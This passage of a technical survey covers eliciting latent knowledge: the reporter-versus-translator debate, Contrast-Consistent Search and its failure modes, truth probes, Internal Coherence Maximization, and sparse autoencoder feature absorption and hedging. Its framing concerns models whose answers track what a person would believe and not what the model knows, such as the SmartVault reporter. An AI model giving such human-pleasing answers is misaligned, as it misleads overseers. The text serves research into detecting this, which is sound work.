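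It is less clear that translation would take more computation than this strategy. The reporter has to detect that people underestimate the effect of X, and the obvious way to do so is to run the whole predictor on several inputs. The computation this takes grows with the size of the predictor, which is what a useful penalty needs. But a model only twice the size of the human one might reveal the same mistake. If the predictor were a trillion times the size of the human model, the reporter could run this intermediate model many times and still use far less computation than the translator. The argument assumes that such a model is available, and the method of adjusting the answers is only a sketch. Christiano and colleagues call their case "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check may well give translation a large advantage.

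### Contrast-Consistent Search

A year later, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used a simple consistency check to train a probe without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), has three steps.

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the language model's activations on each text. Subtract the average over all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the final word no longer separates the two groups.
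3. Train a linear probe that gives the "Yes" text a probability *p* of being true and the "No" text a probability *q*.

The training loss for each question is

$$\big(p-(1-q)\big)^2+\min(p,q)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term is needed because a probe could make the first zero by outputting 0.5 for every input. With *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, both terms are zero. With *p* = *q* = 0.5, the first term is zero and the second is 0.25. With *p* = *q* = 0, the second term is zero but the first is 1.

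The loss is also zero for *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, so a probe that gets every answer backwards does as well as one that gets every answer right. Burns and colleagues reported the more accurate orientation, which takes labels to identify. They also described a way to choose the orientation without labels, using conjunctions.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets. Across the five models that had not already trained on most of the datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after correcting for their bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. They also tried starting the prompt with questions that had been answered wrongly. This had little effect on most of the models, but one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, while CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early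 evidence that a probe could recover correct answers that a model was not giving.

### Zero loss for any property

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy their consistency conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies them. If *p* is 1 and *q* is 0 when a question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, the loss is zero on every question.

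For example, take the property of being exactly three words long.

| Question | Correct answer | Three words? | *p* | *q* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Are cats reptiles? | No | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This probe is right half the time and has the same loss as one that is always right. Farquhar and colleagues extend the result to probes that are not certain. On each question where they want a different answer, they replace both probabilities with one minus their value, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The loss stays the same if its second term treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, which the original version doesn't quite do.

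As with the theorem on unrestricted alignment maps, the proof shows that bad probes exist, but not that training finds them. Limiting the probe's capacity rules out some properties, since a linear probe can't express all of them. Which of the remaining properties the probe learns depends on which ones stand out in the activations, and the consistency loss doesn't affect that.

### Distracting words and other people's opinions

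Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. In one experiment, they gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and used CCS to try to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

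In another experiment, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion and not the review's sentiment. They may only detect whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appears twice, so, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, this result doesn't prove that the probes read a representation of her beliefs.

A further test did not state Alice's opinion on the final question. The model had to identify the topic of a text after seeing examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but did well on other topics. Two methods that ignore consistency were less affected. One of them, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction along which the activations vary most. In general, PCA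 and CCS agreed on more answers than independent methods with the same accuracies would. This suggests that CCS's results come mostly from the contrast pairs and that the consistency loss adds little.

Stricter consistency checks would rule out some false probes. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) extends the CCS loss to sets of related claims, each with several wordings, and measures how closely the probe's answers follow the laws of probability. The word-counting probe would fail this test because it answers yes to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?" but no to the longer question of whether cats are both.

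Alice's opinions could pass a consistency test, because a person's beliefs can be coherent and false. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to affect any method that only adds consistency conditions, since a powerful language model can simulate what other people believe. Burns had responded to a similar worry by suggesting that there might be few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think there are probably many, because predicting internet text requires a model to track the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people.

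Another response is to remove the distraction before training the probe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups the contrast pairs into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. If one cluster contains the "Banana" prompts and another the "Shed" prompts, this removes the average difference between them. The method helps only if the clusters separate the prompts by the distraction, which may not happen when the distraction is Alice's beliefs about companies.

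### Whether truth directions are themselves consistent

CCS also assumes that the model represents truth in the same way for a statement and its negation. To test this, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, used labelled data to train probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities and chemical symbols, and then tested the probes on negated versions of the same statements. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5, which only requires doing better than chance.

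| Model | Topics on which the probes worked under negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

From the larger Llama-2 chat model onwards, four kinds of probe gave almost the same results. Bao and colleagues conclude that earlier failures under negation were due more to the language models than to the probes. When they trained probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

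On the trained Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well with "or" on three of the topics. The choice of layer also matters, since Poulis and colleagues' early-layer probes gave reversed answers. For each model, Bao and colleagues used the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group.

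These results make it more plausible that consistency is necessary for truth in capable models, but they don't show that it is sufficient, because the statements are facts that people know. On such statements, a direction for "most people would accept this" would behave the same way under negation, "and" and "or". Separating it from truth requires cases where the model has learned something that people get wrong, such as those in tests with planted knowledge.

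### Internal Coherence Maximization

A consistent set of labels can still be arbitrary, like the labels based on word count. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add the requirement that a language model should be able to predict each label from all the others. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses the model's output probabilities instead of a probe. It searches for labels *y* for a set of examples *x* that give a high value of

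$$U=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples})\;-\;\text{contradictions}$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is high if the labels follow a pattern the model can pick up from examples. Contradictions are pairs of labels that break a simple rule, such as labels that mark two different answers to the same maths problem as right. Without such a rule, the search could give every example the same label, which is easy to predict but usually useless.

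The search proceeds as follows.

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, preferring unlabelled ones that a rule connects to an example with a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely. The search can also return to earlier examples and correct them.
3. For any contradictory pair, try every consistent combination of labels and keep the best one if it raises the score.
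4. Accept the result if *U* has risen. If *U* has fallen, accept it with a probability that depends on the size of the fall and decreases over time.

With the settings Wen and colleagues report, the search accepts a 5-point drop in the score about 61% of the time at the first step, but only about 2% by the thousandth. The search needs the separate repair step because predictability dominates the score. They usually start with a predictability weight of α = 50, so raising the probability of one label from 0.5 to 0.9 adds about 29 points, while a contradictory pair subtracts only 2.

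They then fine-tuned Llama models on the labels ICM found. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | ICM labels | Supervised labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA questions | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot replies | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |
| Identifying the gender of a blog's author | 79.7 | 80.5 | Not reported |

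The supervised labels are the benchmark's correct ones, except in the chatbot task, where they come from individual crowdworkers. TruthfulQA is especially relevant because its questions invite common misconceptions. Labels that followed those misconceptions might also have been easy to predict from one another, but the search mostly found the correct ones. On the blog task, people were right only 60% of the time, so ICM wasn't limited to what they could judge. Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether Llama's training data included the public benchmarks, though they give other evidence that this doesn't explain the results.

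Logical consistency mattered less than predictability. Removing logical consistency made the TruthfulQA results only moderately worse, but in the chatbot task the search then almost always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about the same as a version trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

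ICM fails if the desired concept isn't salient to the model, meaning the model doesn't readily connect it with the task. Wen and colleagues show this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem is always the one that mentions the sun. The prompt asks only which poem is better, and ICM did no better than guessing. No search for coherent labels could recover this preference, because nothing in the task reveals it.

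### Coherence and the pretrained model

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods can work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under a model that predicts each answer given the earlier ones. If the first answer has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 0.8 given the first, the joint probability is 0.4, and a code based on the model needs about 1.3 bits for the pair. Maximising coherence therefore means choosing the answers with the shortest description. ICM is a closely related method that predicts each label from all the others, so two labels can support each other.

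Qiu and colleagues prove that, when some labelled examples are available, the best worst-case guarantee on accuracy comes from the model closest to the distribution that generated the data. They argue that a pretrained language model is the best available approximation of that distribution. But accuracy here means agreement with answers drawn from the distribution, so if those answers contain systematic human mistakes, the theorem gives no reason to expect the most coherent set of answers to correct them.

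*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods on data less favorable to them. The methods included CCS, PCA and a stand-in for ICM that uses less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples. One dataset contained public statements that varied independently in factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt was about accuracy, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning. With online comments, they tended to sort by toxicity even when the prompt was about another property.

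Two other tests involved problems that a real user might not notice. In one, up to 100% of the training examples belonged to a single class, as when nearly all the computer commands in a log are harmless. In the other, the data mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, and a good method should give the value judgements intermediate scores. No method did reliably well on any of the three tests.

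Canavan and colleagues also tried training several unsupervised predictors, hoping that one would find the right concept, and combining unsupervised training with labels from an easier task. Both helped only partly. Easy labels can rule out punctuation or political leaning, which disagree with the correct answers even on easy questions, but like the SmartVault's training labels, they can't rule out what a careful person would believe.

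## How sparsity selects features in a learned dictionary

A dictionary's fit error measures only the difference between each activation vector and its reconstruction. Unlike a probe or a reporter, a dictionary has no labels to fit, so the sparsity penalty largely determines which features it learns.

### Why reconstruction leaves the dictionary open

Let the columns of a matrix *W* be the dictionary's directions and let *z* list their strengths on one input, so that the reconstruction is *Wz*. For any invertible matrix *R*,

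$$Wz = (WR)(R^{-1}z)$$

so the dictionary *WR* reconstructs every vector just as well, with different strengths. If *R* is a rotation, each new entry is a mixture of the old ones.

Suppose a network represents *rain* along (1, 0) and *music* along (0, 1). Dictionary A has these two directions. Dictionary B has them rotated by 45 degrees, along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Strengths can be negative in this example, and the totals add their absolute values.

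| Text about | Activations | A: active entries | A: total strength | B: active entries | B: total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Music | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries have zero error. A penalty on the number of active entries (L0) favours A if fewer than half of these texts are about both topics, and a penalty on total strength (L1) favours A if fewer than about 41% are. Any other angle has a higher penalty than at least one of these two. If rain and music usually occurred together, either penalty would select B, even though the network's own features would not have changed.

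In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) report on a dictionary trained on synthetic data with known features. It reached almost zero reconstruction loss, but none of its directions matched a true feature. Superposition makes the true features harder to identify, because the dictionary then needs more entries than the space has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the extra entries supply candidate directions but don't establish that the network uses them.

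### The sparse autoencoder's loss

The idea of learning a sparse dictionary is older than its use on language models. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) traces it to Olshausen and Field, who explained the responses of cells in the visual system as a sparse code for natural images. A sparse autoencoder learns such a code with a small network. Its encoder turns an activation vector *h* into strengths *z*, and its decoder turns these back into a reconstruction *ĥ*:

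$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each column of the decoder matrix is the direction of one dictionary unit, and the vectors *b* are learned offsets. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

which is the squared error plus λ times the total strength. Training also has to keep every direction at length 1. Otherwise, halving the strengths and doubling the directions would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Some researchers instead multiply each strength by the length of its direction. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that this version has the same best solutions, up to scaling.

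L1 (the sum of activation strengths) replaces L0 (the number of active units) because gradient descent needs a loss that changes with small adjustments. Lowering a unit's strength from 0.50 to 0.49 reduces L1 by 0.01 but leaves L0 unchanged, so L0 provides no gradient. With the L1 penalty, a unit stays active only if it improves the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty on its strength.

L1 also penalises units that should be active, which makes their learned strengths too low. Suppose a unit has the right direction and a true strength of *a*, and the autoencoder gives it strength *z*. The loss is (*a* − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is lowest at *z* = *a* − λ/2, or at zero if *a* is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a true strength of 1 becomes 0.5. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* to explain the effect, called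 shrinkage. Scaling the strengths up afterwards doesn't fully fix it, because the penalty can also distort the learned directions.

### Other ways of imposing sparsity

The gated autoencoder introduced by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues uses one calculation to determine which units are active and another to estimate their strengths, whereas an ordinary encoder uses a single calculation for both. The L1 penalty applies only to the first calculation. On language models with up to 7 billion parameters, gated autoencoders needed about half as many active units as ordinary ones for a comparable reconstruction.

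*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) replaces ReLU with JumpReLU, which gives each unit a learned threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, a value of 0.2 becomes zero and a value of 1 stays 1. The penalty is λ times L0 itself. A tiny change in the threshold doesn't change the loss on a single input, but it does change the average loss over many inputs, because a slightly higher threshold switches off a few units. Training estimates this effect from values close to the threshold.

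TopK autoencoders have no sparsity penalty in the loss. Instead, they keep the *k* largest values on each input and set the rest to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used this method at OpenAI to train a dictionary of 16 million units on GPT-4. Large dictionaries tend to accumulate dead units, which have stopped activating on any input. In the paper's experiments, up to 90% of units died without countermeasures. Adding a loss that trains dead units to reconstruct the remaining error, and giving the encoder a better starting point, reduced this to 7% in the largest dictionary.

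An autoencoder with a fixed *k* uses as many units on a simple input as on a complicated one. The training method in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead keeps the *n* × *k* largest values across a batch of *n* inputs. One autoencoder trained this way used a single unit on some inputs and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so an input's code doesn't depend on the other inputs in the batch.

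| Method | How it limits activity | What the user sets |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Penalises total strength | λ |
| Gated | Applies L1 only to the choice of active units | λ |
| JumpReLU | Penalises the number of active units | λ, and how close to the threshold a value must be to affect its gradient |
| TopK | Fixes the number of active units on each input | *k* |
| BatchTopK | Fixes the average number per input | Average *k* |

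With any method that uses λ, users learn the number of active units only after training, so they may need several runs to reach a target number. With every method, users also choose the dictionary size.

Researchers mostly compare these methods by how well they reconstruct activations at a given average L0. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU did at least as well as TopK and better than the gated version, and human raters found units from all three similarly interpretable. BatchTopK beat TopK on two smaller models, but Bussmann and colleagues did not test interpretability.

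A better score on this comparison doesn't always mean a better dictionary. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with *k* = 1 could have a unit for every possible direction. Its reconstructions would be perfect and as sparse as possible, but it would reveal no structure. Dorrell finds that under L1, too, a wide enough dictionary gives each direction in the data its own unit. None of these losses penalises the number of units, so the user's choice of size partly determines which features sparsity selects.

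Sparse activity can also arise without a sparsity penalty. In *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, Oursland (2026) trained an encoder whose units compete to account for each input, and penalized units that hardly varied or that duplicated one another. On images of handwritten digits, the units became prototypes of whole digits rather than parts that add together to form digits.

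### When the sparsest dictionary is the right one

Classical theory starts with the easier case, where the dictionary is known and only the strength of each direction is unknown. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives the standard theorem that a representation with fewer active entries than half the spark is the unique sparsest one.

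The five directions from *French* to *verse* lie in a plane. No two are parallel, but any three are linearly dependent, so the spark is 3 and the guarantee covers only inputs with one active feature. The French contract has two active features, and its sparsest representation wrongly uses only *recipe*. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, the spark can be as high as 1,001, which would extend the guarantee to inputs with up to 500 active features.

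Learning the dictionary as well requires varied data. Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that, under three conditions, the data determine the dictionary up to the order and scale of its entries.

- Every input has at most *k* active features.
- No two different sets of strengths with at most *k* active features give the same activation vector.
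- The data contain enough examples of every combination of *k* features.

The proof is short for *k* = 1, where each activation vector is a multiple of one true direction. Any other dictionary that uses one entry per input must therefore have an entry parallel to that direction. No two true directions are parallel, so each needs its own entry. If both dictionaries have the same number of entries, they must match. The theorem doesn't exclude a dictionary with more entries, such as the infinitely wide one.

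For larger *k*, *k* + 1 random examples of each combination are enough, but there may be far too many combinations. A dictionary with 16,384 entries and 32 active at a time, one of the settings that Bussmann and colleagues used, has more than 10⁹⁹ combinations. Later work weakened this requirement. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) shows that a number of combinations that grows only polynomially can be enough, even with some noise. *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2014) goes beyond the limit set by the spark if the directions overlap little. With a largest overlap of 0.1, there could be on the order of 100 active features in the most favourable case. But this result only shows that there is an optimum near the true dictionary, and a search that starts elsewhere may miss it.

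A sparse autoencoder is also limited because it computes all the strengths in one simple step. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in two dimensions with three features, whose true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third features point in opposite directions and nearly cancel, so an autoencoder with exactly the right directions returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Cui and colleagues prove that the best autoencoder recovers the true features when they are so rare that almost every input has at most one. The proof assumes that features occur independently and that their directions are perpendicular or point away from each other.

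In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) allow each input to have several active features, up to a small fixed limit. They require the features' directions to be nearly perpendicular and their strengths not to be too weak on average. They also limit how often features occur together. Of the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature must be well below 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of features. Under these conditions, the features are approximately identifiable, except that another valid dictionary may split one feature into several.

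Chen and colleagues tested the last condition with 256 synthetic features in 48 dimensions, where the co-occurrence threshold is 1/16, or about 6%. They counted a feature as recovered if some unit's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.946 with it. The recovery rate fell sharply as co-occurrence approached the threshold. With a million features, the threshold would be 0.1%.

Training may fail to find the best dictionary, even if that dictionary is correct. An example from Tang and colleagues has two features and two units, and only one unit may be active at a time. One unit responds to both features and reconstructs half of each, while the other never activates. The loss is 1, although 0 is possible, and changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not lower it.

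### Where language models depart from these conditions

The limit on co-occurrence is the hardest to reconcile with language. Legal terms appear in far more than 0.1% of contracts, and narrow concepts often appear only where a broader one does. Dorrell derives properties that any dictionary minimising the L1 loss must have, without assuming how the data were generated. One result is that no unit is active only when another particular unit is active. If a network represents both *animal* and *dog*, and *dog* is never active without *animal*, the best dictionary can't contain both features as they are. This is one source of absorption, in which a unit for a broad concept stays off for some examples of that concept.

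Independent sparse features satisfy Dorrell's conditions, whatever the angle between them. Real autoencoders also passed his tests on their training data, but they failed more often as the test data became less similar to it. Passing therefore shows that a dictionary suits a particular dataset, but the dictionary may not suit the network's behaviour on other data.

*Priors in Time* (2025) shows that TopK and BatchTopK also implicitly assume that the codes for different inputs are independent, although the topic and language of a text usually persist from one word to the next. All these methods assume that each feature is a single direction, which is doubtful because researchers have found activations arranged in circles, which seem to need two dimensions. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that correlated one-dimensional features can also produce a circle when a layer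 compresses them.

Learned dictionaries also don't reconstruct activations exactly, so they don't meet the conditions of a uniqueness proof reported in *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025). The proof shows that a TopK autoencoder's features are unique, up to order and scale, if it has exact sparsity and zero error. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest dictionary, GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the compute.

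Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, therefore propose measuring whether separate training runs find the same features. They report an average correlation of 0.80 between matched units for TopK dictionaries. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than a match with the true features would be, because two runs with the same penalty can make the same mistake.

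### Attaching a label to a unit

A trained unit is a direction and a rule for when the unit is active. To find out what the unit means, a person or a language model looks at texts that activate it and proposes a description, such as "legal language". A test then measures how well the description predicts the unit's activity on other texts.

Descriptions of dictionary units are often too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word *stop*" covers every case, so its recall is perfect. But if only one in ten uses of *stop* follows "don't" or "can't", its precision is 10%. One automated scoring method gave this description a high score because it mostly rewarded recall. The problem grows as dictionaries get larger and their units more specific.

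Gao and colleagues also used a method that requires less compute and describes a unit by short word patterns. It takes a text that activates the unit, finds the shortest ending that still activates it, and checks which words in that ending can vary. For one unit, the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. For another, the figures were 0.06 and 0.05, so the patterns barely predicted when it was active.

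The choice of example texts can also hide a mistake in the dictionary. If a dictionary represents French contracts as *recipe* at strength 0.62, someone who looks only at the unit's strongest activations, near 1, will see recipes and label the unit *recipe*. Random examples from the whole range of activations would include some contracts.

The sparsity penalty plays no part in labeling the units, because researchers propose labels only after training. Swapping the labels of two units changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. The loss therefore can't help a researcher decide whether to label a unit in the SmartVault's predictor "the diamond is safe" or "a person would think the diamond is safe".

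## How a sparse dictionary can misrepresent concepts

Language rarely meets the conditions under which sparsity recovers a network's features, so the dictionary with the lowest loss can differ from the correct one. Researchers have worked out how the two will differ in several cases.

### Absorption

Suppose a network represents *animal* on 30% of inputs and *dog* on 10%, and *dog* is never active without *animal*. Their directions are perpendicular, and each feature has strength 1 when active. The faithful dictionary has one unit for each feature. In an alternative dictionary, the first unit points along *animal* but is off whenever *dog* is active, and the second unit points along the sum of the two directions.

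| Input | Share of inputs | Faithful: active units | Faithful: total strength | Rival: active units | Rival: total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An animal other than a dog | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A dog | 10% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Neither | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so the rival dictionary has the lower loss for any positive λ, whether the penalty is L0 or L1. (The strength of 1.41 is the length of the sum of the two directions, since each unit's direction must have length 1.) The encoder can produce this pattern with one subtraction. If the first unit computes *animal* minus *dog*, its value is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog.

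Training can also reach the rival gradually. If the *animal* unit drops to half strength on dogs and the *dog* unit's direction changes to make up the difference, the total strength on a dog input is about 1.62, between the original 2 and the rival's 1.41. The L1 penalty falls continuously along this path, so gradient descent can follow it.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this effect absorption. Someone who looks at texts that activate the first unit will see cats, horses and birds, and will probably label it *animal*. That label has perfect precision, because it is correct whenever the unit is active, but its recall is only two-thirds. An accurate label would be "animals other than dogs". The second unit's label, *dog*, predicts its activity perfectly but omits part of its effect, because deleting the unit also removes *animal*. If the SmartVault's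 predictor had features for tampering in general and for camera tampering, a unit labelled "tampering" could stay off in exactly the cases where a thief has faked the picture.

Chanin and colleagues first reproduced absorption with four synthetic features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one correct unit for each. When one feature occurred only with another, the units for those two features showed the pattern in the table, and the other two units stayed correct.

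They then looked for it in Gemma-2-2B by having the model name the first letter of a word, a task with a known right answer. One of the model's public dictionaries has a unit that seems to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.81. It is active on most words that begin with S but not on "short", which instead activates a unit that responds to variants of that word. This second unit's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear probe finds for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main unit's cosine. But it is active about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the letter information.

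To check that the model uses this information, they set the "short" unit to zero. This lowered the model's score for the correct letter, relative to other letters, far more than removing any other unit did. After they removed the probe's direction from the unit, setting the unit to zero no longer had a significant effect. The "short" unit therefore carried the information that "short" starts with S.

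The absorption rate measures how often this happens. Among words whose first letter the probe identifies correctly, it is the share on which all the main units for the letter are off and one other unit, at least slightly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the answer. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. The rate is probably an underestimate, since it leaves out cases where the main unit is only weakened or where several units share the absorbed feature. It also covers only spelling, and only the first 17 or so of the model's 26 layers, because by the later layers the model has already moved the letter information to another position in the text. It is unclear how often absorption affects more abstract concepts.

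Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a wider dictionary replaces one broad unit, such as *mathematics*, with several narrower ones, such as *algebra* and *geometry*. One of the Gemma dictionaries has separate units for words starting with a lowercase "l" and words starting with a capital "L". A probe that uses both units identifies words starting with L much better than a probe that uses either one alone. Splitting is fairly harmless, because a researcher who finds both units can combine them. An absorbed concept is harder to put back together, because the missing cases may be in any number of units for particular words, and a researcher can't tell from the main unit that anything is missing.

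### Hedging

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries get wider, but dictionaries with too few units have a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when two features are correlated and only one has a unit, the unit's direction becomes a mixture of both. Minimizing reconstruction error causes this, since partly reconstructing two features can give a lower average error than reconstructing one perfectly.

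Their simplest model has two features with perpendicular directions and a single-unit dictionary. The first feature is active on 25% of inputs, and they varied how often the second is active with and without it.

| Relation between the features | Second feature's frequency when the first is on | When the first is off | What the unit learns | Does a higher L1 penalty help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | The first feature | Not needed |
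| Second implies first | 20% | 0% | The first plus some of the second | No |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | The first plus some of the second | Yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | The first minus some of the second | No |

The L1 penalty discourages a unit from mixing two features only if the mixture makes the unit active more often. When the features are positively correlated, a unit that also responds to the second feature becomes active on inputs that contain only that feature, which increases the penalty. The mixture adds no activations if the second feature never occurs without the first, or if the unit subtracts some of the second feature.

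Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss as they turned a unit's direction from a parent feature towards a child feature that occurs only with the parent. Suppose the parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%, and the unit's strength is the projection of the input onto its direction. If the unit points exactly along the parent, it misses the child whenever it occurs, so the average squared error is 0.1. The error falls to about 0.07 when the direction contains 0.3 parts child to one part parent. If the parent instead occurs alone on 10% of inputs and with the child on 30%, the error falls from 0.3 to about 0.05, and the best direction is close to an equal mixture. The unit is active on 40% of inputs whichever way it points, so L0 does not change. Adding an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 did not change the directions at which the plotted curves were lowest.

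Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They trained a dictionary, then continued training two copies of it, one with 64 new units and one without. If an old unit had partly represented a feature that now has its own unit, the old unit's direction should lose some of that feature. They measured how much the old units had changed along the new units' directions and subtracted the change along random directions.

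On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far higher in dictionaries with 4,096 units or fewer, but some remained at 65,536 units, the largest size tested. It was also higher with BatchTopK than with L1, perhaps because the L1 penalty prevents some mixing of positively correlated features. In one case, a single unit added to a dictionary turned out to respond to style sheets in the code of web pages. The existing unit that changed most along the new unit's direction responds to "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link style sheets and other files.

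So changing the dictionary's width reduces one error but increases the other. Even very wide dictionaries seem to miss some of a model's features, and most concepts in language are correlated with others, so Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to be the norm.

### The wrong number of active units

A dictionary with enough units can still mix features if too few units may be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built a model with five features, each active on 40% of inputs, so an average input contains two. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. A BatchTopK dictionary trained with an average L0 of 2.0 learned all five features correctly.

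Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then lowered the target to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, but training moved away from it. The units for the four other features each took on some of the first feature's direction, but none of one another's. When they made the correlations negative, the same units took on a negative amount of the first feature's direction, and when they removed the correlations, there was no mixing. Negative mixing may be more troublesome for language models, because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. A unit for French poetry could include a negative amount of *Harry Potter*, which has no sensible meaning.

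A larger model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11 shows why training moves in this direction. With only five active units per input, a dictionary with all the correct directions had a mean squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained dictionary, whose units were mixtures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove, for a simple case with two features, that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the loss when L0 is too low.

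Dictionaries are usually compared by their reconstruction error at a given L0, but this comparison can favor the wrong one. If the L0 is too low, the correct dictionary for a language model would have a higher reconstruction error than a worse dictionary.

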